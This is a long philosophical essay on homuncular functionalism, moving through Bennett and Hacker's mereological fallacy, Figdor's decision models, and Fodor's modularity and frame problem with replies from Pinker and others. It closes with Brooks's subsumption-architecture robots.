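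Kenny accepts that we need a brain to remember things. He compares the brain to a car's brakes, which enable the car to slow down. Likewise, the person has the ability to remember, and the brain is the "vehicle" of that ability. A homuncular functionalist could accept this and still ask how the vehicle works, just as a mechanic can explain how brakes work in terms of their pedal, fluid and pads.

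According to *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism* (Balderas Rosas, 2014), Kenny thought that applying words like "remember" to a part of a person was not strictly a fallacy but led to fallacious arguments. One of his examples is the idea that we recognise a friend by comparing her with a mental picture. To use the picture, we would first have to recognise that it is a picture of her. Kenny says of a similar theory of seeing that what we wanted to explain "turns up grinning and unexplained in the shape of the manikin". But the problem here is the old regress, which would be just as bad if we invented a new word for what the manikin does.

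### The clock and its parts

The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker turned Kenny's objection into a critique of neuroscience as a whole in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003). They called the mistake the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006), they point out that a clock keeps time but its fusee, a cone-shaped pulley, does not, and that an aeroplane flies but its engines do not. They allow that some psychological words apply to parts, since a leg can hurt and a head can itch. But a brain can't move closer to get a better view or jump out of a predator's way, so they think it makes no sense to say that a brain sees a predator.

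One of Bennett and Hacker's examples is research on split-brain patients, whose surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the thick band of nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. If an experimenter shows a picture only to the right half, the patient's left hand may pick out a matching object although the patient can't say what the picture was. If the experimenter asks about the choice, the patient may make up a reason. Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga explained this by saying that the right half can't tell the left half what it has seen, so the left half has to produce its own interpretation of what the left hand is doing. Bennett and Hacker reply that the cut and the division of labour between the halves explain part of the behaviour, and that crediting the halves with knowledge adds nothing and hides how much we don't know.

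They are half right. We can restate the first part of the explanation without any knower: signals from the picture reach the areas that control the left hand, but not those that control speech. This restatement is informative, and "can't tell the left half" is harmless shorthand for it. The second part is harder to restate, because making up a plausible reason takes about as much intelligence as anything the patient does. Dennett would call this a loan of intelligence, because the explanation relies on an intelligent part without explaining how that part works. We can see this problem without a theory of what "interpret" means.

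Bennett and Hacker also deny that computers calculate. They argue that calculating requires grasping many concepts and following rules that one knows. This definition would exclude both the multiplying machine and the clerk who works by rote, even though the clerk's job was to calculate. If someone insists on the definition, we can say instead that the machine "produces products", without changing the account of how it does so.

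### Believing, sort of

Dennett had also warned against confusing people with their brains. In *Content and Consciousness* (1969), he distinguished explaining what people do by their sensations, beliefs and wishes (the personal level) from explaining it by what goes on in the brain and nervous system (the subpersonal level). For example, we can say that a woman pulled her hand off a stove because it hurt, or we can describe the nerve signals that made her arm move. Dennett agreed that the woman, not her brain, is in pain.

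Drayson, in *The personal/subpersonal distinction*, stresses that Dennett thought an explanation could be subpersonal and still be psychological. Psychologists in the 1960s had begun to divide abilities such as seeing depth into subcapacities such as evaluating information, and to assign each of these to a part. OECS, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives a well-known later example, the model of working memory that Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch published in 1974. It explains how someone does a sum in her head by means of three parts:

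- a phonological loop, which stores and rehearses speech-like sounds,
- a sketchpad, which handles what things look like and where they are, and
- a central executive, which coordinates the other two and sorts relevant information from irrelevant.

The central executive is the kind of homunculus that Newell complained about. But the phonological loop has a narrow function, and later psychologists have divided it further, into a store and a part that rehearses.

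In his 2007 reply to Bennett and Hacker, Dennett agreed that it would be a fallacy to credit a part of the brain with full belief or desire. He claimed only that parts have diminished versions of these, without everyday implications such as responsibility and comprehension. He called these versions "hemi, semi, demi, proto, quasi, pseudo intentionality" (quoted in Better Movement's *Does The Brain Think?*). Dennett thought part of a brain can sort of believe that there is an open door ahead, just as a small child can sort of believe that her father is a doctor before she knows much about what doctors do.

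Bennett and Hacker answer that the child behaves in some of the right ways. She says "Daddy is a doctor" and points to his office when someone asks where the doctor is. They argue that no part of her brain can do these things. They say a brain sort of believes things only in the sense that it is sort of an ocean because it has waves. They also ask whether a part that sort of believes something has a reason to act, or only a sort of reason for a sort of action.

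Likening a brain to the sea, as the joke about the ocean does, doesn't let anyone predict anything about the brain. By contrast, if one part of the brain rehearses speech sounds, then repeating an irrelevant word aloud should interfere with remembering a phone number more than with remembering a shape. Psychologists can test this, so "rehearses" has some content even though that part doesn't know whose number it is. The question about reasons is a stronger objection, because the diminished belief of a part clearly does not do everything that a belief does. Dennett has to say which of the usual consequences of belief still follow, and he can't do that just by listing prefixes.

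Balderas Rosas describes a dilemma for Dennett. If he applies psychological words to parts, he commits the mereological fallacy, and if he doesn't, he can't apply the intentional stance to them. She tries to resolve it through the way Dennett combines that stance with the design stance, which deals with the jobs of a system's parts. The psychological word specifies a task, and the theorist then has to divide the task into simpler ones until a mechanism can do each of them. Bennett and Hacker themselves allow researchers to extend a word by analogy or use it as a metaphor, and using a psychological word only to specify a task seems to be one of these uses.

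Some philosophers who liked Dennett's distinction drew a sharper line with it than he did. When John McDowell explains an action by someone's beliefs and desires, he aims to show that the action was reasonable. It is sensible to take an umbrella because you believe it will rain, whereas a neuron's firing has causes but is neither sensible nor foolish. Hornsby's *Personal and Sub-Personal* (2000) defends Dennett's early distinction in a similar spirit. Drayson points out that these philosophers apply words such as "believes" only at the personal level, whereas Dennett introduced the distinction to defend their use below it. They have a point about reasons, but it doesn't settle whether a part can store, compare or predict something, since we can describe these activities without calling them reasonable.

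### Must the parts be stupider?

Other critics think that Dennett conceded too much by making the capacities of the parts smaller. As Figdor reports, Joseph Margolis argued in 1980 that we have no prior obligation to explain a capacity by less intelligent ones. Freud, for example, explained people's behavior by a complex unconscious mind. Many psychologists rejected his theory, but not because it made the unconscious too intelligent.

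Freud was not trying to explain what intelligence is. Suppose a man forgets a dentist's appointment because part of him recognised it as unpleasant and kept it from his attention. This could correctly explain why he forgot, but it would not explain how anything recognises an appointment, which is what a homuncular functionalist needs to explain.

Elliott Sober made nearly the same distinction in 1982, using the example of planets and atomic nuclei, which both rotate. In another of his examples, an animal digests food partly because parasites inside it digest. We then want to know how living things in general get energy from their surroundings, and how the same laws apply to the host and the parasites.

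Figdor developed these points into an argument against homuncular functionalism as a whole, first in her book *Pieces of Mind* (2018). It goes roughly like this:

1. Homuncular functionalists require each part to have a different and simpler capacity than the whole, because they think the explanation would otherwise be empty.
2. Scientists often give the same capacity to a whole and its parts, and their explanations are not empty. A monkey learns to swing through trees by grabbing and releasing vines, and as it learns, neurons in its brain release a chemical called glutamate.
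3. So repeating a capacity is not a fault in itself. At worst, it leaves the explanation incomplete until someone finds out how the part does what it does.
4. Someone could reply that the mind is an exception because it is so mysterious. But then the problem is the mystery, and repetition would be harmless if we understood deciding as well as we understand rotating.
5. Rotation is not mysterious, for two reasons. We are familiar with it from spinning tops and dancers, and we have equations that tell us what is rotating and what isn't, whatever it is made of.
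6. We are familiar with deciding and predicting from our own case, and psychologists now have equations for them too.
7. So scientists can test whether a part decides or predicts. They have no need to assume that it does so only in a diminished sense, or to discharge it.

Figdor also objects that if Dennett can answer every report of memory in a part of the brain by saying that it isn't *real* memory, no evidence could ever count against him. That would be a serious fault in a theory that is supposed to be scientific. Dennett could avoid it by saying what the part can't do. For example, the phonological loop can repeat a number but can't dial it or know whose it is, and these limits are facts about the loop whether or not we call its capacity memory.

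### A model of a simple decision

Figdor's main example for step 6 is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978. It covers quick choices between two answers, such as whether a blurred picture shows a house or a face. According to the model, a person accumulates evidence until there is enough for one answer, then responds.

The arithmetic is easy in a version with separate glimpses. Suppose the picture shows a house, and each glimpse favours "house" with probability p and "face" with probability q = 1 − p. If the person answers as soon as one side is n glimpses ahead, the chance of answering correctly is 1 / (1 + (q/p)ⁿ).

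| Glimpses that favour the right answer | Lead needed | Correct answers | Average number of glimpses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 69% | 3.8 |
| 60% | 4 | 84% | 13.4 |
| 80% | 2 | 94% | 2.9 |
| 80% | 4 | 99.6% | 6.6 |

A person who needs a bigger lead makes fewer mistakes but takes longer. With a clearer picture, the same person is faster and more accurate. People in experiments likewise make more mistakes when told to hurry, and take longer when told to be careful.

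In Ratcliff's model, evidence comes in continuously. Over a very short time dt, the total evidence x changes by dx = v dt + s dW. The drift v is how strongly the picture favours one answer, and s dW is random noise of strength s. The person responds when x reaches one of two thresholds. Researchers can fit these numbers to part of a record of someone's answers and response times, then check whether the model reproduces the rest.

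Ratcliff based his model on data about people, so nobody could be sure it would fit other animals. Figdor reports that Dasgupta, Howcroft Ferreira and Miesenböck applied it to fruit flies in 2014, to test whether a genetic flaw that also affects humans changes how flies decide. They found that the gene, FoxP, influences how fast and accurately flies choose. Figdor concludes that the model can reveal decisions where we would not have thought to look.

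The flies are good evidence that simple animals make decisions of this kind, but a fly is a whole animal, not a part of one. Bennett and Hacker could accept the result, since they never denied that whole animals decide. In *Human Beings*, Hacker says that when an animal without language decides, it only stops being undecided and doesn't weigh reasons or draw a conclusion from them. A fly that hesitates and then chooses seems to decide in this sense.

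A more relevant example of Figdor's is the temporal-difference model of learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto worked on in 1981. It describes how something can learn to predict a reward. Suppose a drop of juice always follows a light. The learner stores a number for the light, which starts at 0, and after each drop moves it halfway towards 1, the value of the juice. The number becomes 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. If a sound regularly comes before the light, the sound's number moves towards the light's number in the same way, so the learner comes to predict juice as soon as it hears the sound. Sutton and Barto suggested that the model might apply to groups of neurons as well as to dogs and people. In 2001, Suri and Schultz used it to simulate real patterns of neural activity.

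If a group of neurons does work this way, it seems hard to deny that it predicts juice in some sense. But the example also helps Dennett, because we can say that the neurons literally predict and still explain how they do so by dividing prediction into simpler operations. The learner only has to subtract one number from another, halve the difference and add it on, which the multiplying machine could do with a few more gates.

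### What a deciding part would explain

It is less clear that fitting the equations is enough to make something a decision. The same mathematics describes a speck of dust that drifts in moving water, while molecules knock it about, until it touches one of two walls, and the speck doesn't decide anything. The comparison with planets fails here because anything that satisfies the equations for rotation does rotate. Figdor could answer that her models link stimuli to responses, and the speck has neither. That seems right, but then we have to establish that something is a stimulus for a part before we can use the equations to show that the part decides.

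Suppose that a group of neurons passes every test, and that a woman says "house" because this group has settled on "house". We have learned something about where in her brain the decision takes place. According to the model, the group decides by accumulating evidence up to a threshold, but that was already the model's explanation of how the woman decides before anyone had found the neurons. Finding a part that decides therefore tells us no more about what deciding consists in.

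Figdor accepts that such an explanation is incomplete, and asks what would be missing if we could also explain how deciding works at every level where it occurs. Nothing would be missing, but a brain has a finite number of parts, so if we keep dividing, we must reach something that decides although none of its own parts do. To explain how it decides, we need to show how parts that don't decide can together produce a decision. That is what Dennett meant by discharging a homunculus, so Figdor has not made it unnecessary. She has shown that some steps can repeat a capacity, which makes no progress towards discharging the homunculus but doesn't prevent a later step from doing so.

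The drift-diffusion model does divide deciding into simpler parts, since adding up evidence and comparing the total with a threshold both take less intelligence than deciding. However, it takes the drift as given. Something has to determine which patches of light and dark in a real picture count as evidence for a house rather than a face, and Ratcliff's equations don't explain how this is done. Lycan gave much the same job to the librarian in his face recogniser.

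## Fodor: modules, and why central cognition resists decomposition, 1983 to the present

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor argued that psychologists could study specialised parts of the mind to explain tasks that use only a narrow range of evidence, such as judging a blurred picture from its patches of light and dark. But he argued that nobody had any idea how to explain the way people work out what to believe or what to do next, a task in which anything they know can count as evidence.

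### What a module can't use

*Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1985) begins with the blink reflex. If an old friend jabs a finger towards your eye, you blink, even if you are certain he would never hurt you. The reflex doesn't use what you know about him. A chess move, by contrast, depends on whether the player wants to win, what she knows about the game and what she thinks her opponent is planning.

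Fodor thought that perception involves inference, as thinking does, but resembles a reflex because it is unaffected by some of what a person knows and wants. The light that reaches the eye doesn't settle what is out there, so the visual system has to add information of its own. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line that ends in reversed arrowheads looks longer than a line of the same length that ends in ordinary ones. It still looks longer after you have measured both, even if you want the illusion to go away. Fodor thought this was good for survival, because "prejudiced and wishful seeing makes for dead animals".

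Fodor called a system like this a "module" and called its isolation "informational encapsulation". A module is like a special-purpose computer with its own database. It can use that database and current input from the senses, but it can't access at least some of what the person knows.

Encapsulation is the essential mark of a module, but Fodor expected modules to have several other features. Each deals with one kind of subject matter and is largely innate. Modules are also fast enough that people can repeat what they hear with a delay of about a quarter of a second. They tend to depend on particular brain mechanisms and to break down in characteristic ways. They also work whether we want them to or not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* gives his example that English speakers can't hear English as mere noise. Modules produce simple outputs, so vision might identify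 a dog or a chair, but not protons.

The illusion supports only the conclusion that some of our knowledge doesn't affect what we see. We can't tell from it how much does. The case for modularity in language is more doubtful. In *So How Does the Mind Work?* (2005), the psycholinguist Steven Pinker gives the sentence "Ashley said that Sue will leave yesterday", which sounds contradictory even though it could sensibly mean that Ashley said it yesterday. This suggests that the process that works out grammar can't use our sense of what the speaker probably meant. But Pinker adds that few specialists believe this process is as modular as Fodor claimed.

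Modules suit homuncular functionalism well because a psychologist can list the information a module can use and study how it works without first explaining the rest of the mind. Fodor thought this was why research on perception had made progress. Brain damage also provides evidence of the boundaries between modules, since it can selectively impair language or object recognition. A module that infers an object's shape is still a homunculus that researchers have to explain in terms of simpler parts, but encapsulation limits how much information those parts have to process.

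### Anything may matter

Central cognition, Fodor's term for forming beliefs and making plans, has two properties that modules lack. The first is that it is "isotropic", meaning that anything a person believes may turn out to be relevant to anything else. Pinker illustrates this with the definition of art, which might depend on whether all human cultures have art. That might depend on the age of cave paintings, which we estimate by radiocarbon dating. A discovery about radioactive decay could therefore change what we count as art.

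Fodor also called central cognition "Quinean", after Quine, because how good a belief is depends on properties of the whole system of beliefs, such as how simple the system is with that belief included. Rey's *Remembering Jerry Fodor and his work* traces this idea to Pierre Duhem. When an experiment doesn't come out as predicted, a scientist can give up her hypothesis or blame the apparatus or a background assumption, and nobody has an adequate theory of how she chooses.

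One of Fodor's everyday examples is a person who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella. It matters that clouds bring rain, but it may also matter that her brother borrowed the umbrella last week, which has nothing to do with the weather. If she has a million beliefs and can check a thousand per second, checking them all will take about 17 minutes, yet she decides before she reaches the door. Some facts also matter only in combination. Her meeting with a client at the old office may be irrelevant until she remembers that the office is a long walk from the station. A million beliefs make about 500 billion pairs, which would take nearly 16 years to check at the same speed.

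Philosophers call this the frame problem, a name they took from artificial intelligence. There it first meant the technical problem of stating in logic what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged, such as a chair's position when someone paints it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, the technical problem is more or less solved, but the philosophers' version is a separate question.

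Dennett illustrated the frame problem in 1984 with a story about three robots. *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem* (Shanahan and Baars, 2005) retells it. Each robot has to fetch an object from a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The first pulls the wagon out, but hasn't inferred that this will bring the bomb, which is also on the wagon. The second tries to work out every consequence before it acts, and the bomb explodes just after it has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The third is supposed to ignore irrelevant consequences, but it is still adding thousands of them to a list of things to ignore when its bomb explodes. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

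Applied to homunculi, his argument goes roughly like this:

1. Any belief may be relevant to any other, and how good a belief is depends on the whole system.
2. A part that can use only its own small store of information will miss whatever is relevant outside it.
3. A part that can use everything has to pick out what matters from all that the person knows, which is the ability we wanted to explain.
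4. So either the parts can't do the job, or one of them does all of it.

In the second case, the regress starts again, because the inner agent needs the same ability as the whole person. The little man Fodor described in 1968 had this problem when he had to choose the right pamphlet from his library. By 1983 Fodor had turned the problem into a half-serious law that the more global a mental process is, the less anybody understands it.

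The argument is weakest at step 4, which assumes that if no single part can take account of the whole system, the parts can't do so together either.

### The same problem in the steps of a computation

Fodor's *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000) replies to Pinker and others who thought computation and natural selection could explain most of the mind. Fodor still regarded the computational theory of mind as the best available, but he thought it applied only to local processes, most of which occur in modules.

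In the kind of computation Fodor had in mind, each step depends only on the form of the symbols it works on. A machine can infer "the street is wet" from "if it is raining, the street is wet" and "it is raining", whatever else it has stored. But how much a thought complicates a plan doesn't depend on the thought's form. In an example of Fodor's that Pinker quotes, the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates your plans if you intend to sail to Chicago, but not if you intend to drive. A machine could treat all its beliefs as one enormous sentence, but then it would have to process all of them at once. Fodor advised his colleagues to leave such reasoning alone and "wait until someone has a good idea".

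Susan Schneider's *Yes, it does*, another reply to Fodor, separates two problems. One concerns features that a thought has only as part of a larger plan, such as how much it complicates that plan. The other is how to find what is relevant. The Chicago example is about the first, and Pinker answers it easily, since even a very stupid program could check the wind before sailing and not before driving. But a programmer who adds this check has already noticed that wind matters to sailors. She can't add a check for everything that might matter, such as a strike by Chicago's drawbridge operators. Finding what is relevant is therefore the harder problem, and Pinker's answer to the example doesn't address it.

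### Modules all the way up

Some of Fodor's critics thought he should have extended modularity to central cognition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind*, Dan Sperber and Peter Carruthers hold that the whole mind is modular. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, take a similar view. On this view, known as massive modularity, central cognition consists of modules for things such as physical objects, living creatures, other people's minds and detecting cheats.

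Carruthers accepts much of Fodor's reasoning. In a passage Shanahan and Baars quote, he says a processor that had to consult all of a person's beliefs would face an "unmanageable combinatorial explosion". Fodor concluded that the usual kind of computation can't explain central cognition, whereas Carruthers concluded that no part of the mind consults all of a person's beliefs.

Fodor objected that something must send each problem to the right module. A module that detects cheats needs to receive cases in which people exchange favours or goods, and he thought nobody knew how the mind recognises such cases. If a dispatcher recognises them, the dispatcher is a homunculus with much of the intelligence that the modules were supposed to explain.

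Pinker replied that psychologists have had an idea about this since 1944, when Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed that people automatically see certain moving shapes as agents who help or hurt one another. The mind may therefore recognise some social situations, such as a chase, from simple patterns of movement. But an insurance contract is also an exchange, and it involves no movement. Pinker accepts that movement is not enough, and suggests that some systems take their input from others, such as one that infers people's goals. That might work, but it needs a description of the systems detailed enough to show that none of them does the job of Fodor's dispatcher.

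Pinker also denies that his specialised systems are modules in Fodor's sense. They use some kinds of information first but can also draw on the rest. This is more plausible than a mind made of isolated modules, and it helps with false leads, since someone predicting how a rock will bounce doesn't treat it as having opinions. But it gives up the isolation that made Fodor's modules easy to explain. If a system can use any information, we have to explain how it selects what to use.

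Carruthers's *Moderately Massive Modularity* proposes a compromise in which the central system is not itself a module but is built from the resources of several modules. On his account, language combines the modules' results. A sentence like "the man who cheated us is behind the blue door" can join information about people, colours and places. This explains how thoughts from different modules can be combined, but not why we think of one combination rather than another.

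### Local steps with global results

Pinker's best reply challenges the assumption in step 4. He describes constraint networks, in which each unit stands for a possible fact and affects only the units it is connected to. Connected units strengthen each other if their facts fit together and weaken each other if their facts conflict. The network then settles into a consistent state without any unit checking the whole for consistency.

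His example is the Necker cube, a drawing of a wire cube in which either of two faces can appear to be in front. If each of the eight corners could be near or far, there would be 256 combinations, but only two make a cube. The network arrives at one of these two because each unit responds to its neighbours. Parts with local information can therefore produce a result that depends on the whole.

It is less clear how far the example extends. The builder of the cube network can put in all the right connections by hand. A network for the woman with the umbrella must already connect the clouds to her brother. Pinker suggests that connections can be innate, learned or deduced, and that shared content helps us find distant facts. Mercury may remind us of water because both are liquid, and we may then realise that mercury would also freeze if it got cold enough. But milk is liquid too, and Pinker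 doesn't explain why we think of water's freezing point rather than the price of milk. He offers these networks only as a first approximation.

Fodor had also considered whether people get by with rules of thumb. He thought this would not solve the problem, because choosing a rule also takes judgement. Someone who can't decide whether to invest in potatoes might follow Jones's advice, but how far to trust Jones depends on what else they know about Jones and the market. This is very close to Ryle's regress, in which choosing the right maxim already takes good sense.

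Pinker answered that people often don't choose sensibly, as when they buy shares because a brother-in-law did. If a rule of thumb simply takes effect in certain circumstances, nobody has to choose it, and the regress stops just as it did at Turing's control unit. A mind like this will make many mistakes, which fits how people invest but fits less well with how often we remember the right thing at the right moment in ordinary life. Chow (2013) argues that human cognition avoids some of the difficulties raised by the philosophers' frame problem rather than solving it, and that the rules of thumb proposed so far miss an important aspect of the problem.

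Pinker also thought Fodor exaggerated what needs explaining, because many of Fodor's examples came from the history of science. Thousands of scientists take centuries to reach such results, using instruments and journals, whereas everyday reasoning happens in one head within seconds. Fodor's only reply, that human cognition is unlikely to have changed radically a few hundred years ago, misses the point. Still, an individual scientist had to think of using radioactive decay to date a painting.

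### Specialists who volunteer

Shanahan and Baars doubt that a large number of beliefs is a problem in itself. A computer can find any item in a sorted index of a billion in about 30 comparisons, because each comparison halves the number left. The 17 minutes in the umbrella example came from checking the beliefs one at a time, which is also how Dennett's robots worked. But to use an index, you have to know what to look up, and the woman with the umbrella doesn't know to look up her brother. Shanahan and Baars set aside facts that have to be inferred from other beliefs, because they think how far people can draw such inferences is a separate question from how people pick out what is relevant.

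Shanahan and Baars propose that no central process has to search for relevant information. In the global workspace theory, which Baars developed in the 1980s, many specialised processes work at the same time and compete for access to a shared workspace. The winner's message is broadcast to all the others, which respond to it and compete again. When someone looks at an inkblot, Fodor's central process would have to check whether it resembles a face, then a butterfly, and so on. In a global workspace, a process that detects elephants is always running and responds when the blot resembles one.

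This is close to Selfridge's pandemonium, and Shanahan and Baars mention a version in which each process rates its own relevance and the one with the highest rating wins. The main addition is that the winner's message goes back to all the demons, so one thought can lead to another. The theory therefore divides central cognition among homunculi without a manager who has to know everything, a division that step 3 seemed to rule out.

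Each specialist still has to detect when it is relevant. This is fairly easy for the elephant specialist, which only has to match a shape. It is much harder to say what would make the memory of lending out an umbrella respond to clouds. Shanahan and Baars look to computer models of analogy, which have to find a useful comparison among many stored cases. One of these, MAC/FAC, first runs a quick, crude comparison on everything in memory, then examines the few best candidates carefully. Another, ARCS, can take time proportional to n²m⁴ in the worst case, where n is the number of stored cases and m the number of statements in the largest. Doubling the number of cases would then quadruple the time. Shanahan and Baars admit that ARCS gives their argument only modest support.

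They also cite a 2001 brain-scan study in which words that people consciously saw activated wide areas of the brain. When another image hid the same words so that people didn't notice them, the words activated only visual word areas. This supports the idea of a broadcast but doesn't explain how the specialists judge what is relevant.

### Building a capacity and explaining it

Fodor's argument can support two easily confused claims. The first is that no computer could do what central cognition does, and the second is that we can't explain central cognition by dividing it into parts. Pinker complains that the first claim is unclear, because Fodor may have meant that no Turing machine could do what central cognition does at all, or only that none could do it as quickly as a person.

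Artificial intelligence has made both versions of the first claim very hard to defend. Large language models, trained on enormous amounts of text, can answer open-ended questions on almost any subject within seconds while running on ordinary digital computers. If you tell one you plan to sail to Chicago on a windless day, it can point out the problem even though no programmer wrote a rule about wind. A supporter of Fodor could still ask how well a machine must perform to count as having solved the frame problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) notes that researchers had no shared criteria for this and proposes a test for language models.

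How these models work also bears on Fodor's argument. Most of them use a mechanism called attention. For each word, the model calculates how much weight to give every earlier word, and uses these weights to combine information from all of them. In a text of 1,000 words, that means about half a million pairs, which a computer can handle easily. What the model learned in training is in the strengths of the connections through which the signals pass, so the model doesn't have to search through it one fact at a time. Each operation is simple arithmetic, much like those of Block's multiplying machine, yet the answer can depend on the whole text and on facts from unrelated subjects. So step 4 is wrong, at least for machines, because parts that each do something simple and local can together find what is relevant.

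This doesn't refute the second claim. Fodor remarked in 2000 that artificial intelligence was generally supposed to be engineering rather than science, and Rey reports the same attitude, that a machine may solve a problem that takes intelligence without solving it as people do. A breeder can produce faster horses without knowing how muscles work. Similarly, the engineers who train a language model choose a general design and a training method, and training sets the connections. They don't first divide the task of finding what is relevant into simpler tasks. Saying that the model gives more weight to the relevant words doesn't explain how it does so, just as saying that Lycan's librarian finds the right face doesn't explain how the librarian finds it. Fodor also had separate objections to neural networks as models of thought, which he and Zenon Pylyshyn published in 1988.

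Homuncular functionalists are nevertheless better off than they were in 1983, because they can now point to trained networks that do the work of central cognition and consist of mindless parts. But they know only the top and bottom levels of the hierarchy, which are the ability to find what matters and the additions and multiplications that produce it. An explanation in Dennett's or Cummins's sense also needs the levels in between, with subcapacities that a person can understand. If researchers find these in a trained network, they will have explained how one machine copes with relevance, but will need separate evidence that people do it the same way. If there are none to find, Fodor was right that dividing central cognition into parts wouldn't explain it, although he was wrong about what computers can do.

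## Brooks: dividing a robot by behaviour instead of by function, 1986–1991 and after

Dennett's three robots failed in the room with the bomb because they drew too few conclusions or too many. Around the time Dennett published that story, the roboticist Rodney Brooks began building real robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and these drew almost no conclusions.

Most mobile robots of the time worked through a chain of tasks, which *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) lists as sensing, turning the sensor data into a model of the world, planning, carrying out the plan and controlling the motors. A homuncular functionalist would probably start with a similar division, in which a perceiver reports to a planner, who gives orders to a mover.

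Brooks objected to the chain on engineering grounds. None of its parts does anything useful alone, so the robot can't run until someone has built a version of every part. Anyone who later improves one part must either keep its connections the same or change the neighbouring parts too. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, adds that the world may change while the robot is still planning. If one step turns out differently than expected, the robot may also carry out the remaining steps in the wrong situation, and its makers then have to press the emergency stop button.

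Brooks instead divided the robot by its observable behaviour. At level 0 it avoids touching things, at level 1 it also wanders, and at level 2 it explores by heading for distant places that look reachable. Five higher levels range from making maps to reasoning about how objects behave. By 1986 he had built the first two levels and part of the third.

The engineer starts with a complete robot that can only do level 0, tests it thoroughly and never changes it again. Each new layer then adds a level to the working robot. Brooks called this design a subsumption architecture, because a higher layer can subsume, or take over, the role of a lower one. (This has nothing to do with what Cummins called subsumption.)

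Brooks turned the design into a general thesis in "Intelligence without Representation" (1991). He rejected central models of the world and explicit representations of goals, but allowed each layer to pick up the few aspects of the world that matter to it. In "Elephants Don't Play Chess" (1990), he argued that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail, so the robot only has to sense the right things often enough.

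### How one layer takes over from another

Each layer is a network of small finite-state machines, which switch between a fixed number of states as Block's Coke machine does. Brooks added timers and storage for a few values, and in 1986 none of his machines needed more than sixteen states. The machines share no memory and communicate only by sending short messages along wires.

A higher layer affects a lower one through extra wires. A wire that *inhibits* a machine's output blocks its messages for a short time. A wire that *suppresses* a machine's input also blocks the usual messages, but puts its own in their place. In the version Brooks (1989) describes in *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network*, each block lasts only two clock ticks, or 0.08 seconds, so the lower layer takes over again almost at once if the higher layer stops sending messages.

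Brooks's first robot, Allen, had a ring of twelve sonars, which measure distance by echoes. Its layers worked like this:

1. At level 0, a machine called Feelforce treats every obstacle as if it pushed the robot away. The push weakens with the square of the distance. Feelforce adds up the pushes, and if the total is large enough, a machine called Runaway sends the steering a command to move away. Another machine, Collide, sends a signal to halt whenever something is straight ahead.
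2. At level 1, Wander picks a new heading every ten seconds or so. Avoid treats this heading as a pull, adds it to the pushes from Feelforce and sends the result to the steering. This message suppresses Runaway's command.
3. At level 2, if the robot has been idle for a few seconds, Whenlook inhibits wandering and starts a search for a long stretch of free space. Pathplan then sends Avoid headings in that direction, which suppress Wander's.

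Suppose Wander sets the heading to north, with a pull of 1, and a box is two metres away to the north-east. The box pushes the robot south-west with a force of 1/2², or 0.25. If Runaway were in control and this push were large enough, the robot would move south-west. Avoid adds the push to the pull and gets a heading about 12 degrees west of north. If the box were only one metre away, the push would be 1 and the heading would be 67.5 degrees west of north. In both cases, Avoid keeps the robot moving partly north while turning it away from the box.

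The higher layer replaces only Runaway's command. It still relies on Feelforce, and Collide can still stop the robot. Avoid deals with boxes, so Pathplan doesn't have to.

Allen could get out of some kinds of trouble without a part that detected trouble. A sonar error sometimes made it choose a goal on the far side of a wall. It drove towards the goal until the pull of the goal and the push of the wall nearly cancelled out, and then Avoid sent no more commands. Allen stood still, and Whenlook started a new search because the robot was idle.

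### What the robots did

Brooks's robot Allen spent a few hours wandering around a laboratory and a machine room. It hit nothing, although Brooks admits that the moving obstacles were "careful to move slowly". Two people could herd it through a doorway by walking towards it. Its control system ran on a separate computer, and it explored by sonar because its vision system wasn't ready. Brooks later gave two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, three control layers each, so that they avoided obstacles, wandered and chased moving things. The whole program fitted on a chip with 256 gates.

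Herbert, which Jonathan Connell programmed, was more ambitious. It had 24 small processors, 30 infrared sensors, a laser for finding objects and an arm, and its job was to steal empty soda cans from people's desks. None of its behaviours sent messages to any other. When the laser system found a can, it drove the robot until the arm was in front of the can. The arm then started to move because its own machines detected that the wheels had stopped. The hand closed when something broke a beam of infrared light between its fingers, so a person could also hand Herbert a can.

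Accounts differ on how well Herbert worked. Brooks reported that it had picked up cans more than a hundred times and had once done the whole job, from finding a can to bringing it back. Gat calls the robot very unreliable and says there is no record of it completing the job flawlessly. They may both be right if the one complete run had flaws, but either way Herbert's parts worked much better than the robot as a whole.

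The six-legged Genghis weighed about a kilogram and was 35 centimetres long. It could walk with 32 machines, five for each leg and two for the robot as a whole. A step goes like this:

1. One of the two central machines sends a signal that makes a leg lift.
2. A machine on that leg detects that it is up and swings it forward.
3. The other central machine adds up how far forward or backward all six legs point. Since one has moved forward, it tells all the legs to move back a little. The raised leg doesn't get this message, because its forward swing suppresses it. The legs on the ground push back, and the robot moves forward.
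4. Another machine puts the raised leg down.

The first central machine can lift either three legs at once every 1.2 seconds or one leg every 0.4 seconds. These two ways of walking, which insects also use, differ only in how many legs lift at a time and how often.

Brooks then added machines that ease off when a leg meets too much force, and others that correct this reaction when the body tips forward or back. He tested the robot on a flat surface with one obstacle five centimetres high and measured how much its tilt varied over twelve seconds, using the standard deviation of its tilt-sensor readings.

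| Version of the network | Forward and backward tilt | Sideways tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Simple walking | 3.59 | 0.62 |
| With force balancing | 2.33 | 0.45 |
| With correction for tipping as well | 1.92 | 0.46 |

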